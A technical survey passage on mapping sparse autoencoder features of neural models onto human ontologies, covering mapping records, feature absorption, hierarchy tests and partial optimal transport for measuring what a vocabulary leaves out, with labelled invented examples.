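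The share of unmapped items can also understate how much detail is lost. Kohler, Boscá and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging openEHR and OMOP*, mapped 198 templates for hospital records to a data model for research. They assigned the code for "No matching concept" to 8.59% of the main concept fields and 7.1% of the coded answers. These figures leave out cases where they used a broader term. For example, a heart-failure scale distinguishes classes IIIa and IIIb, but the target vocabulary has only class III. Both classes count as mapped, although the difference is lost. A report on features should therefore count broad matches as well as features with no match.

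How broad a term can be depends on the purpose of the map. *A SNOMED CT Mapping Guideline for the Local Terms* (Sung, Park and colleagues, 2023), written for South Korean hospitals, maps "alcohol-related seizure" to the general concept "situation-related seizures" for insurance claims, but to "alcohol withdrawal-induced convulsion" for exchanging records between hospitals. Similarly, a broad label may be enough for an overview of what a model represents, but not for someone who wants to suppress one feature and predict the effect.

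### Keeping the rejected matches

Biomappings is a public collection of links between biomedical terms. Software proposes matches by comparing names, and curators mark them as correct, incorrect or uncertain. *Prediction and curation of missing biomedical identifier mappings with Biomappings* (Hoyt, Hoyt and Gyori, 2023) reports 9,274 confirmed mappings, 1,215 rejected ones, 67 uncertain ones and 40,691 predictions awaiting review.

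Curators keep a record of rejected mappings so that the software doesn't propose them again and another curator doesn't have to check them. For example, the software wrongly matched CL14, a line of bowel-cancer cells, to "XPCS2BASV Cl-14", a line of connective-tissue cells with a similar name.

The software's accuracy depended on how many easy matches were left. Between 97% and 98% of its 586 predictions for one pair of cell-line resources were correct, but only 63% to 68% of its 186 predictions for another pair. In the second case, existing mappings already covered most of the cell lines, so the remaining ones were harder. The same is likely to happen with features. A method that labels the easy ones accurately may still have a much higher error rate on the rest.

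Rejected mappings also help find errors. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, but a curator has rejected a match between A and C, at least one of the three decisions is wrong. This check exposed a false match between "severe dengue" and "dengue shock syndrome".

Another check is to look for two terms from the same vocabulary that both exactly match a third. This also works for features, because two features from the same SAE that exactly match the same concept should fire on nearly the same cases. The three ESM-2 features that share the TonB label fail this check. Only f/1503 should be recorded as an exactMatch, and the two broader features as narrowMatches.

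In SSSOM, a curator records a rejection by entering "Not" in a separate column. Matentzoglu and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a user will overlook the column and read the rejection as a match. The rejection applies only to the relation in that row, so "not exactMatch" leaves open whether a broadMatch holds.

The SSSOM standard has a separate entry for a search that found no matching term. According to Mapping Commons' *Class: NoTermFound*, part of the SSSOM documentation, a curator can enter it in place of the missing term and should also name the source that was searched. Readers can then distinguish a failed search from a rejected candidate or a term that nobody has examined.

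### A record for features

A similar record for a model's feature needs to identify the feature (by model, layer, dictionary version and number) and the vocabulary version. It should give the best term, the feature's relation to that term, and the precision, recall, dataset and activation cut-off. It should also list the other evidence, the mapper and reviewer, the date and the rejected terms. If no term fits, the mapper should record that.

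Users can assign the relation from precision and recall, using the first row below that applies. The cut-offs are only examples, and users should choose their own to suit their purpose.

| Precision and recall | Relation from feature to term |
|---|---|
| Both at least 0.9 | exactMatch |
| Both at least 0.75 | closeMatch |
| Precision at least 0.9 | broadMatch (the feature is narrower) |
| Recall at least 0.9 | narrowMatch (the feature is broader) |
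| Either at least 0.5 | Partial overlap |
| Neither reaches 0.5 | No match |

SKOS has no relation specifically for partial overlap. The nearest is relatedMatch, which covers any association, but SSSOM allows users to add their own relations. The scores must also be clearly better than chance. For example, every hospital note concerns a patient, so the term "patient" has a precision of 1 for any feature. If several broader terms pass, the mapper should choose the narrowest.

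Suppose a researcher studies three features of a language model on 10,000 hospital notes, using a list of diagnoses and symptoms. The values below are invented.

| Field | Feature 12 | Feature 87 | Feature 301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on which it fires | 40 | 600 | 150 |
| Best candidate (number of notes) | Diabetic ketoacidosis (400) | Atrial fibrillation (300) | Seizure (410) |
| Notes with both | 38 | 285 | 33 |
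| Precision | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Recall | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Relation | broadMatch | narrowMatch | No term found |
| Other evidence | Blood sugar is near normal in most of the notes | Also fires on other irregular heart rhythms | Writers often express doubt about a diagnosis |
| Rejected candidates | High blood sugar | Palpitations | Seizure, fainting |
| Mapper and reviewer | Clinicians A and B | Clinicians A and B | Clinicians B and C |

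The F1 scores are 0.17, 0.63 and 0.12. With an F1 cut-off of 0.5, feature 87 would get the label "atrial fibrillation", which would be wrong for 315 of the 600 notes it fires on. Features 12 and 301 would both count as unmatched, although only feature 301 has no close counterpart on the list. The record distinguishes these cases and shows where a new term might help.

Some features need more than one row. Sung and colleagues map "right or left hemicolectomy", the removal of one side of the colon, to two separate SNOMED CT concepts. A feature that responds to two unrelated diagnoses could likewise have two rows. Transport-based matching would instead divide the feature's weight among several concepts.

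### Where features differ from terms

Ontology terms come with definitions, which can reveal differences that the terms' names and uses do not. Bello and colleagues map an ontology of traits in mammals, used mainly for mice, to one for humans. "Hypospadias", a misplaced opening of the urethra, has almost the same name in both, but the human term applies only to males, while the mammalian term applies to both sexes. "Polycystic kidney" in the mammalian ontology has the same machine-readable definition as "polycystic kidney dysplasia" in the human one. Only the written definition shows that the human term requires cysts in both kidneys.

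A feature has no written definition. If every patient with kidney cysts in a dataset had them in both kidneys, a feature that responds to any kidney cyst would perfectly match the human term for cysts in both kidneys. SKOS relations are meant to follow from what two concepts mean, but precision and recall measure only how far the feature and the term cover the same cases in one dataset. An exactMatch between a feature and a term is therefore a weaker claim than an exactMatch between two terms.

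The record needs to include the dataset, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a neuron's label can change completely with the set of pictures used. Matentzoglu and colleagues write that SSSOM treats each mapping as true in every context. They list this as a limitation even for medical terms, some of which are interchangeable only for certain patients.

The relation also depends on the activation cut-off, a setting that medical terms don't have. Suppose that with a higher cut-off, feature 87 fires on only 150 notes, and 144 of them mention atrial fibrillation. Its precision is now 0.96 and its recall 0.48, so the relation changes from narrowMatch to broadMatch. Neither record is wrong, but a relation means little unless the cut-off is recorded with it.

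People who map terminologies can also settle a question by asking the curators. The mammalian ontology once had separate terms for a midface that is set back and one that is underdeveloped, while the human ontology listed them as synonyms. After the two teams discussed this, the mammalian team merged its terms. Mondo's curators hold workshops with clinicians and discuss disputed terms on a public website. Researchers can't settle questions about a model's features this way, because nobody defined the features and so nobody can say what they were meant to cover.

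Researchers can, however, run experiments on a feature. To test the description of feature 12, they could change only the blood sugar values in notes about ketoacidosis and see whether the feature's activation changes. They could also suppress the feature and see how the model's output changes. These results belong in the record next to the scores, since a feature may match a concept without affecting the output as its label suggests.

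It is also worth having two people map each feature independently, but their agreement is weaker evidence for features than for terms. Lau and colleagues' mappers could look up each concept's full name, parents and children. If two people label a feature from the same few strongly activating examples, they may make the same mistake. Their agreement is more informative if they see different samples, including weak activations and cases where the feature does not fire.

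Finally, terms have more stable identities than features. The mammalian ontology never deletes an identifier, and if a term's meaning changes too much, its curators retire the term and create a new one. Rovai and Rovai run an automatic check that reports when a term they mapped to has been renamed or withdrawn. A similar check can keep the vocabulary terms in a feature record up to date. But training a new SAE, even on the same model, can produce quite different features, and feature 87 in the new dictionary may be unrelated to feature 87 in the old one. The researcher then has to repeat the scoring and mapping for the new features.

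## Checking whether relations between concepts match

Matching features to terms one at a time leaves out the relations between the terms. In a biological ontology, sharks are a kind of fish, while whales and dolphins are mammals. An image classifier can have a good detector for each of these animals and still represent sharks and whales as similar because they look alike. A table listing three exact matches would not show this mismatch. To find it, a researcher has to compare how the model relates the concepts with how the ontology does.

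### Passing a model's outputs up a human hierarchy

Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, make this comparison using a model's uncertainty. They assume that a model tends to confuse concepts it represents as similar. A model that has learned human categories should confuse apples with other fruit more often than with motorcycles.

The method needs a human abstraction graph, in which each link runs from a specific concept to a more general one. For an image classifier, Boggust and colleagues used the hierarchy of CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes and 20 broader groups. For each test picture, they gave each class the probability the model assigned to it, and each broader group the sum of the probabilities of its classes. If the model gives 0.6 to oak, 0.2 to maple and 0.2 to pine, "trees" gets 1.

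Their main measure, abstraction match, is the drop in entropy from one level to the next. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across concepts, and is 0 when one concept has all the probability. The table applies abstraction match to three invented cases that resemble their examples.

| Classes given 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | Values one level up | Entropy before and after (bits) | Reduction |
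|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, maple, pine | Trees 1 | 1.37, 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish 0.6, aquatic mammals 0.4 | 1.37, 0.97 | 29% |
| Elephant, mushroom, bus | Three groups: 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.37, 1.37 | 0% |

The class probabilities alone make the model look equally unsure in all three cases. The hierarchy shows that in the first case the model has only failed to identify the species of tree.

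Two other measures compare parts of the graph. Concept co-confusion is high when a model often divides its probability evenly between two particular concepts. Subgraph preference is how often the highest value in one part of the graph exceeds the highest value in another.

The classifier was right on 67.7% of the pictures. In nearly half of all cases, its predictions fell within a single class or a single broader group, but these cases included only 18% of its mistakes. Half of the mistakes came from pictures where its predictions spanned at least four unrelated concepts. Most errors were therefore not confusions between similar classes, such as two kinds of tree. Some human categories did fit well. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes under "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty.

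Boggust and colleagues also tested five language models on sentences with a missing occupation or place, using WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy. On an existing benchmark that compares one specific answer with one general answer, BERT-large preferred the specific answer in 42% to 72% of cases, depending on the task. When the researchers compared all the more specific answers with all the more general ones, the figure rose to between 82% and nearly 100%. But when they compared correct occupations at any level with all the incorrect ones, the model preferred a correct occupation only 1% of the time.

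These percentages need some care because the measure takes the highest value on each side. The side with more words has more chances to produce the higher value, just as a larger dictionary has more chances to match a concept. The last comparison is between a few correct words and a very large number of incorrect ones.

### When the human hierarchy is at fault

A poor match can also come from a poor hierarchy. CIFAR-100 requires exactly five classes in every group, so its vehicles are split into two groups with no meaningful difference between them. The classifier's uncertainty did not follow the group "vehicles 2", and there is little reason why it should. By contrast, the human categories for sharks and whales are zoologically correct, but pictures 32 pixels wide hardly show gills or blowholes. Boggust and colleagues suggest using better pictures if the model has to learn biology, and a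 hierarchy based on appearance if it does not.

They found a more serious fault in ICD-9, an older version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Instead of a model's outputs, they used the codes that hospital staff had assigned to 3,372 patient records and passed these up the hierarchy. Four coding experts examined the results and were concerned by how many catch-all codes they saw, such as "other and unspecified anemias", often with several on one record. Some of this was poor coding practice, since a careful coder would ask the doctor for details. But ICD-9 also offers these catch-all codes next to the specific ones, and the WHO made the codes more specific in the next version. A model trained on such records could match the "unspecified" categories very well without learning anything about a disease.

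Abstraction alignment uses only a model's outputs, so it cannot show whether the features inside the model are related in the same way as the outputs. It also reveals little about a model that gives nearly all its probability to the right answer, because that leaves little uncertainty to propagate up the graph.

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a human-made list of 1,448 concepts in 53 categories to select SAE features of the language model Gemma 2, then mapped which features lie close together. In the later layers, features for food and for electronic devices formed separate groups. Food and animal features met at a cluster containing sugar, honey and bee, which are related in life although the list does not group them together. But Yan and colleagues selected features by their machine-written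 descriptions, so a wrong description puts a feature in the wrong category, and a search for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News.

### Feature absorption

An SAE can also break a relation between concepts that the model itself represents correctly. Suppose the SAE has one feature for tennis and another for tennis rackets. A tennis racket implies tennis, so both features should fire on a picture of a racket. If the model represents tennis by a direction t and rackets by a direction r, the picture's activation contains t + r.

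The SAE can rebuild this with two features, one for t and one for r. But training rewards it for using few features at a time, and it can rebuild exactly the same activation with one feature by giving the racket feature the combined direction t + r and leaving the tennis feature off. This is the hard form of feature absorption, in which the general feature stays off when the specific one fires.

If 150 of 1,000 tennis pictures show a racket, the tennis feature fires on the other 850. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.85, which would count as a closeMatch under the example cut-offs given earlier. These scores do not show that the 150 missed pictures all contain a racket. The label "tennis" fails on exactly those pictures, so anyone who uses the feature to find tennis pictures will miss all of them.

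Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first described the problem in *A is for Absorption*. They built artificial data from four known features. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE learned a version of the general feature that did not activate when the specific one was present. It still recovered the two unrelated features.

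Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2. One SAE feature appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that information. Switching off the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when they first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction. So the model did represent that "short" starts with S, even though the first feature did not fire.

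To measure how common this is, they looked for words on which a probe identified the first letter but all the main features for that letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if a single other feature, pointing partly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure excludes cases where absorption is spread across several features or the main feature is still weakly active. The measure also fails in later layers, where the model has already moved the letter information to another position in the text. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version that avoids this problem by calculating how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction.

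Absorption is different from feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as several narrower features in a larger SAE together covering the cases of one broad feature, with almost no overlap. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Both features have accurate names, and a user can combine them.

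The word "absorption" also has a nearly opposite use. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to cases where one general feature, such as "fruit", replaces the features for apples and pears. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present, each represented by the shared fruit direction plus a part of its own of length α, and each active feature adds λ to the loss. Separate features add λk and leave no error. A single fruit feature adds λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it gives a lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). Trained SAEs switched between the two solutions close to this predicted point in 12 of 16 artificial settings. Here the general label "fruit" is accurate and "apple" has no matching feature, whereas in the tennis example the general label is inaccurate.

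An ontology helps to detect absorption, the kind of mismatch that Chanin and colleagues describe. For each general feature, a researcher can calculate recall separately on each narrower term in the ontology. If a "tennis" feature has a recall of 0 on "tennis racket" and 1 on every other narrower term, that points to absorption. If a racket feature fires on the missed cases, the researcher can map "tennis" to the two features together.

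### Testing whether features form a hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for a hierarchy of features and a score for each. The table applies them to a general feature, "tennis", and narrower features such as "tennis racket" and "tennis serve".

| Requirement | In the example | Score |
|---|---|---|
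| Interpretability | Each feature responds to a recognisable concept | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "racket" | How often the narrower feature's images are more alike |
| Sibling similarity | "Racket" and "serve" are related | Similarity of their most activating images |
| Activation implication | If "racket" fires, "tennis" fires | Share of "racket" cases in which "tennis" is active |
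| Activation dominance | "Tennis" is usually at least as strong as "racket" | Share of joint cases in which this holds |
| Frequent refinement | "Tennis" usually fires with a narrower feature | Share of "tennis" cases with an active narrower feature |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" is stronger when its narrower features are | Rank correlation with the strongest narrower feature, when at least one is active |

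Hard absorption lowers activation implication. Conditional correlation detects a soft form, in which the general feature stays on but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. For example, if "racket" has strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four pictures and "tennis" has strengths of 8, 7, 6 and 5, activation implication and dominance are both perfect, but the conditional correlation is −1. This could happen if the racket feature's direction contains part of the tennis direction, since a stronger racket feature then leaves less for the tennis feature to supply.

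With soft absorption, the label "tennis" is still true whenever the feature fires, but the feature's strength does not reliably indicate how much tennis is in the picture. A cut-off can also turn soft absorption into hard absorption. A user who counts "tennis" as active only above 6.5 will miss it in the two pictures with the strongest racket activations.

Grandien and colleagues tested six types of SAE on representations from three image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and the image part of Gemma 4. Five of the six types do not produce an explicit hierarchy, so they built one from 500,000 images. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was active at least 90% of the times the specific one was. They then scored the hierarchy on another 500,000 images.

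This rule largely guarantees a high activation implication. It also removes the worst cases of hard absorption from the test, because it does not link the racket feature to a tennis feature that never activates on rackets. When Grandien and colleagues linked features by a different similarity measure, activation implication was substantially lower. The scores for strength are more informative, because the rule does not directly determine them.

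On CLIP, a standard SAE produced a graph containing about a third of its 6,144 features, mostly on two levels. Features higher in the graph were usually more general than the ones below them, and siblings were similar. But activation dominance and conditional correlation were low. The average conditional correlation was positive for every type of SAE with a graph, though each type had many groups where the correlation was negative. The results were similar for all three encoders, which suggests that the problem comes mainly from how researchers train SAEs.

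Changes to the training helped with some requirements at the expense of others. An SAE trained to work at several levels of sparsity produced a deeper graph that included more than half of its features, and its general and specific features fired together more often, but soft absorption remained. Another type of SAE, with a fixed hierarchy built in, showed that a hierarchy can pass the activation tests without having meaningful links. Its features fired together consistently, but the lower features often had no clear meaning and were no more specific than the ones above them.

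A hierarchy of features can also make sense but differ from the one people would choose. One general feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, probably because CLIP learned from images with captions and the word "pool" applies to several of these things. Another covered both angels and birds. Each of the specific features could match its own term perfectly, but no ontology of objects would group those terms this way.

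### Do language models share human categories?

Studies of language models seem to disagree about whether their categories resemble human ones. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. They grouped the vectors that more than 40 models assign to these items into as many clusters as there were human categories. At the models' best layers, agreement with the human categories was about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

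The models did much worse on typicality, which is how good an example an item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" is also closer to the vector for "bird". The correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models, although BERT reached 0.38. Layers that separated the categories best tended to do worse on typicality.

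They also found that models compress their categories more tightly than people do. Their score is the sum of a complexity measure, which rises as the categories get finer, and the average squared distance between items and the centre of their category. A lower score means more efficient compression, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. This is weak evidence of a difference between models and people, because the clustering method picks groups to minimise distances between the models' vectors, while people made the human categories without seeing those vectors. The human categories would probably score worse even if the model had learned them fairly well.

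Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a more positive conclusion with Llama 3 70B. They gave the model a few descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and took the model's representation just before it named the concept. By comparing each concept's representation with the average for each category, they assigned 91% of concepts to the correct human category. They also predicted human ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82.

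The choice of models does not explain much of the disagreement, since Shani and colleagues also included Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. The representations explain some of it, since Shani and colleagues used words alone or in simple prompts, while Xu and colleagues used full descriptions with worked examples. When Xu and colleagues ran their category test on FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, accuracy was 78%. Their better representation improved on this, but the simple word vectors already captured most of the category structure.

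Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. A model can represent cheetahs as fast and tortoises as slow without placing typical animals closest to the word "animal". The high correlations on Xu and colleagues' scales therefore do not contradict the low ones for typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared the probabilities models assign to sentences that call a typical or an untypical item "a type of" its category. Models identified the typical item more accurately when people's responses separated the two items more clearly, which suggests some sensitivity to typicality that distances between single words may not capture.

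Different measures do not explain everything, however. Xu and colleagues also predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Their predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of 68% set by how well people agree with each other. The errors were worst when people had relied on colour or texture, which a model trained only on text may represent poorly.

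Even the ranking of models depends on the method. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Llama's representations of descriptions matched human similarity judgements better than FastText did. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025), FastText and another set of fixed word vectors did better than BERT and GPT-2. A more direct test of the disagreement would compare the distances between Xu and colleagues' representations of robins, penguins and birds with the typicality ratings that Shani and colleagues used.

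## Measuring what the vocabulary leaves out

After matching the features they can, researchers usually want to measure how much of the model remains unnamed. The unmatched mass is the share of a model's features, weighted in some stated way, that no concept in the vocabulary fits well enough. Researchers choose both the weights and how close a fit must be, and either choice can make a small gap large.

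### Four ways to weight the features

Every feature counts equally in most published rates, including Lu and colleagues' 21.3% and the annotation rates for single-cell models. Researchers can instead weight each feature by how much it fires, how much of the variance in the model's activations it accounts for, or how much it affects the output. The table compares these weights for four invented features on 1,000 inputs. The features' directions are at right angles, so the variances they account for can be added together.

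| Feature | Has a matching term | Inputs × strength | Total activation | Variance | Rise in loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 9.00 | 0.04 |
| B | No | 600 × 1 | 600 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| C | No | 100 × 2 | 200 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| D | No | 50 × 4 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Unmatched share | 75% of features | | 50% | 13% | 90% |

Feature A accounts for most of the variance because it fires strongly, while feature D is rare but affects the output most. Two researchers can therefore report 13% and 90% for the same model and both be right.

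The share of features that the vocabulary leaves out depends heavily on how the SAE divides concepts among features. *AlignSAE* (2025) describes a method for giving each concept its own feature. In the ordinary SAE it used for comparison, each of six ontological relations was spread over hundreds to thousands of features. If an SAE spreads one unnamed concept over 500 features and a named one over five, counting features makes the vocabulary seem to leave out far more than it does.

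*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) weights each feature by its energy, the average of its squared activation. Energy is close to variance, but it also counts a feature that fires equally strongly on every input. Weighting the features in the table by energy would give an unmatched share of 15%. Energy depends on the text as well as the model, so the same SAE can have a different unmatched mass on hospital notes than on news articles.

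Features' effects on the output are the hardest to add up. In Yeh and colleagues' coin-flip example, removing any one flip reduces the prediction to guessing, so each flip seems to account for the whole result. It is safer to remove all the unmatched features at once and measure the total rise in loss.

How to weight the features depends on what the figure is for. A curator looking for terms to add may want to count features equally, since each unmatched one is a candidate. Someone who relies on explanations of a model's decisions needs to weight features by their effect on the output, because features with little variance can still determine the answer.

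### How transport forces a match

Optimal transport is a way to move one set of weights onto another at the lowest total cost. Suppose several bakeries supply several cafés, and each route has a price per loaf. A transport plan lists how many loaves each bakery sends to each café, and the optimal plan is the cheapest one that delivers everything. When the method is used to match features with concepts, features replace the bakeries, concepts replace the cafés, and a measure of how badly each feature fits each concept replaces the price per loaf.

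Let aᵢ be the mass of feature i, bⱼ the capacity of concept j, cᵢⱼ the cost of matching them, and Pᵢⱼ the mass that the plan moves from i to j. Balanced transport solves this problem:

minimise the sum of cᵢⱼPᵢⱼ, where each feature sends out exactly aᵢ and each concept receives exactly bⱼ

Here is a small case with three features and two concepts.

| Feature | Mass | Cost to concept 1 (capacity 0.5) | Cost to concept 2 (capacity 0.5) |
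|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The optimal plan sends feature 1 to concept 1 and the other two features to concept 2. Its total transport cost is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.27. Feature 3 fits neither concept, but balanced transport has to place all the mass, so it matches feature 3 with concept 2 anyway. This match accounts for more than half of the total cost.

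Features that match nothing can also distort the total. *Unbalanced CO-Optimal Transport* (Tran, Janati and colleagues, 2022) studies a related method that aligns both the samples and the variables of two datasets. It proves that under balanced rules, a fixed share of outliers can raise the transport cost without limit as they move further from the rest of the data. Under relaxed rules, the cost levels off.

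### Putting a price on leaving mass unmatched

Partial transport lets a feature keep some or all of its mass, at a price τ (tau) per unit. If rᵢ is the mass that feature i keeps, the problem becomes:

minimise the sum of cᵢⱼPᵢⱼ plus τ times the sum of rᵢ, where each feature's sent and kept mass add up to aᵢ and each concept receives at most bⱼ

With τ = 0.5, leaving feature 3 unmatched adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the total, less than the 0.16 added by matching it to concept 2. The total falls to 0.21, and the unmatched mass is 0.2. With τ = 0.85, leaving it unmatched would add 0.17, so the plan matches it again and the total returns to 0.27. Feature 3 fits concept 2 equally poorly in both cases.

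| Price τ | Features left unmatched | Unmatched mass |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 and 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Above 0.8 | None | 0 |

An unmatched mass therefore can't be interpreted without its τ, and reporting the whole range of τ that gives the same figure is better still. Here the figure is 0.2 for any τ between 0.2 and 0.8, so it hardly depends on the exact value chosen. If it changed with every small step in τ, it would mostly reflect the researcher's choice of τ.

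In *Cross-Material Magnetic Core Loss Prediction via Operating-Condition Matching and Partial Optimal Transport*, Yao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to match measurements of two magnetic materials. Before training their model, they set τ to the 95th percentile of the squared distance from each measurement of the first material to its 35th nearest neighbour in that material. For features, a researcher could similarly collect pairs that curators have already accepted as matches and set τ to the 95th percentile of their mismatch. "Unmatched" would then mean that a feature fits worse than nearly all accepted matches.

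The same τ can also mean different things in different formulas. Ratnayaka, Nichols and Wang (2024), in *Learning Partial Graph Matching via Optimal Partial Transport*, penalize unmatched mass on both sides and prove that a pair can be matched only if its cost is at most the sum of the two penalties. In the small case, a penalty of 0.5 on each side would allow matches with a cost of up to 1. The plan would then match feature 3 with concept 2, a match that a one-sided penalty of 0.5 excludes.

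Unbalanced transport is a broader term for methods that relax the requirement to place all the mass. Many of them use a smooth penalty instead of a fixed one. *Shape-of-You* (2026), a paper on matching points between photographs, gives a common version of this penalty. It multiplies a weight ρ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the plan's totals depart from the original masses. A very large ρ brings back balanced transport, and a smaller one lets the plan leave mass out.

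The smooth penalty is less convenient for counting unmatched features because even good matches lose some mass. If only the features carry a penalty and the concepts have no capacity limits, a feature of mass a whose lowest cost is c sends out a × exp(−c/ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the three features send out 82%, 67% and 20% of their mass. The unmatched mass is 0.35, and more than half of it comes from features 1 and 2, which fit well.

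### Where researchers already use transport

To match two ontologies, An, Kalinowski and Greenberg represent each term as a vector and use balanced transport between the two sets of vectors (*Exploring Wasserstein Distance across Concept Embeddings for Ontology Matching*, 2022). Across 21 pairs of conference ontologies, a similarity score based on the total transport cost correlated at 0.77 with the actual overlap between the ontologies. Individual matches were less dependable. In one small example with the source terms "document", "writer" and "topic", the method pairs "topic" with "paper", although "subject area" is available. An and colleagues therefore treat the pairs as candidates and filter them by comparing each term's neighbours.

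They also give less weight to terms that are far from any counterpart. "Topic" gets 0.24 of the mass, whereas equal weights would give it 0.33. This weighting is sensible for finding good matches, but it would spoil a measurement of unmatched mass because the features that fit worst would count least.

Concept bottleneck models use transport to match parts of an image with concepts. Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the balanced form and give background patches less mass to reduce their influence. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow*, argue that balanced transport still forces arbitrary matches for background regions and assigns mass to concepts absent from the image. They use an unbalanced form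 and raise the cost of matching background regions. They aim to discard the unmatched mass, whereas someone judging a vocabulary wants to measure it.

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) also use transport, here to compare SAE features with each other. They describe each feature by the model's internal states on the words where it fires most strongly, calculate the transport distance between these descriptions, and match each feature to its nearest counterpart in another layer. They prove that the method finds the true nearest feature if it is closer than the runner-up by more than twice the measurement error. The nearest feature may still be a poor match. If the two nearest candidates are at distances of 5 and 9, the choice between them is clear, but both may be too distant.

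Suvorikova and colleagues instead match two whole dictionaries using balanced transport, with a smoothing term that spreads a little mass over every pair. They then report the share of mass matched at a transport cost below a threshold. This comes close to measuring unmatched mass, but mass that fits nothing can displace good matches before the threshold is applied.

Suppose two features and two concepts each have a mass of 0.5. Feature 1 has costs of 0.1 to concept 1 and 0.4 to concept 2, and feature 2 has costs of 0.5 and 0.9. Balanced transport matches feature 1 to concept 2 and feature 2 to concept 1, because this totals 0.45 and the opposite arrangement totals 0.50. Both matches have costs above a threshold of 0.3, so neither feature counts as matched. Partial transport with τ = 0.3 keeps the match between feature 1 and concept 1 and leaves only feature 2 unmatched.

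### Adapting partial transport to features and an ontology

No published work appears to use partial transport to match SAE features with an ontology. Doing so would mean adapting the method and making three further decisions, about costs, capacities and sampling.

The unmatched mass depends on the cost as much as on τ. The three invented features from the hospital notes show this. Feature 12 is narrower than its term and fires on 40 notes, feature 87 is broader than its term and fires on 600, and feature 301 has no close term and fires on 150. Suppose the researcher weights each feature by its number of notes, sets τ to 0.5 and puts no limit on the concepts. If the cost is 1 − F1, features 12 and 301 are unmatched, which is 24% of the mass. If it is 1 − precision, features 87 and 301 are unmatched, which is 95%. If it is 1 minus the larger of precision and recall, only feature 301 is unmatched,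 which is 19%.

The last option is best for finding features with no related term, as long as the researcher excludes terms such as "patient" that apply to every note. The first option suits someone who needs labels that describe features closely. Suvorikova and colleagues' cost, which is based on how strongly two features fire together, behaves like the first option. When a feature and a concept are each either present or absent, their similarity equals the square root of precision times recall, so Feature 12 would get only 0.30 despite its high precision.

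Capacities cause a different problem because they can increase the unmatched mass without any change in the vocabulary's terms. In the small case with three features, suppose concept 1 had a capacity of only 0.3. With τ = 0.5, the other 0.2 of feature 1 would stay unmatched even though it fits concept 1 at a cost of 0.1, and the total unmatched mass would double to 0.4. An ontology does not specify how much feature mass a term can hold, so it is probably better to leave out capacities in most cases.

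Partial transport then matches each feature to its closest concept if the distance between them is less than τ, and otherwise leaves it unmatched. A table of each feature's best score, with a cut-off, gives the same answer. Capacities are useful only when there is a reason for them, such as when comparing two dictionaries whose features must account for the same activity.

Such comparisons can reveal absorption. Suppose one SAE has separate features for tennis and tennis rackets, while in another the racket feature has absorbed 15% of the tennis feature's energy. In an idealised model of this case, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the best plan sends 85% of the mass of the first SAE's tennis feature to the second SAE's tennis feature and 15% to its racket feature. The plan splits the mass this way because the masses of the second SAE's features limit how much each can receive. Without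 such limits, plain transport never needs to divide a feature, even one that responds to two unrelated diagnoses. Such a feature therefore still needs two rows in the record.

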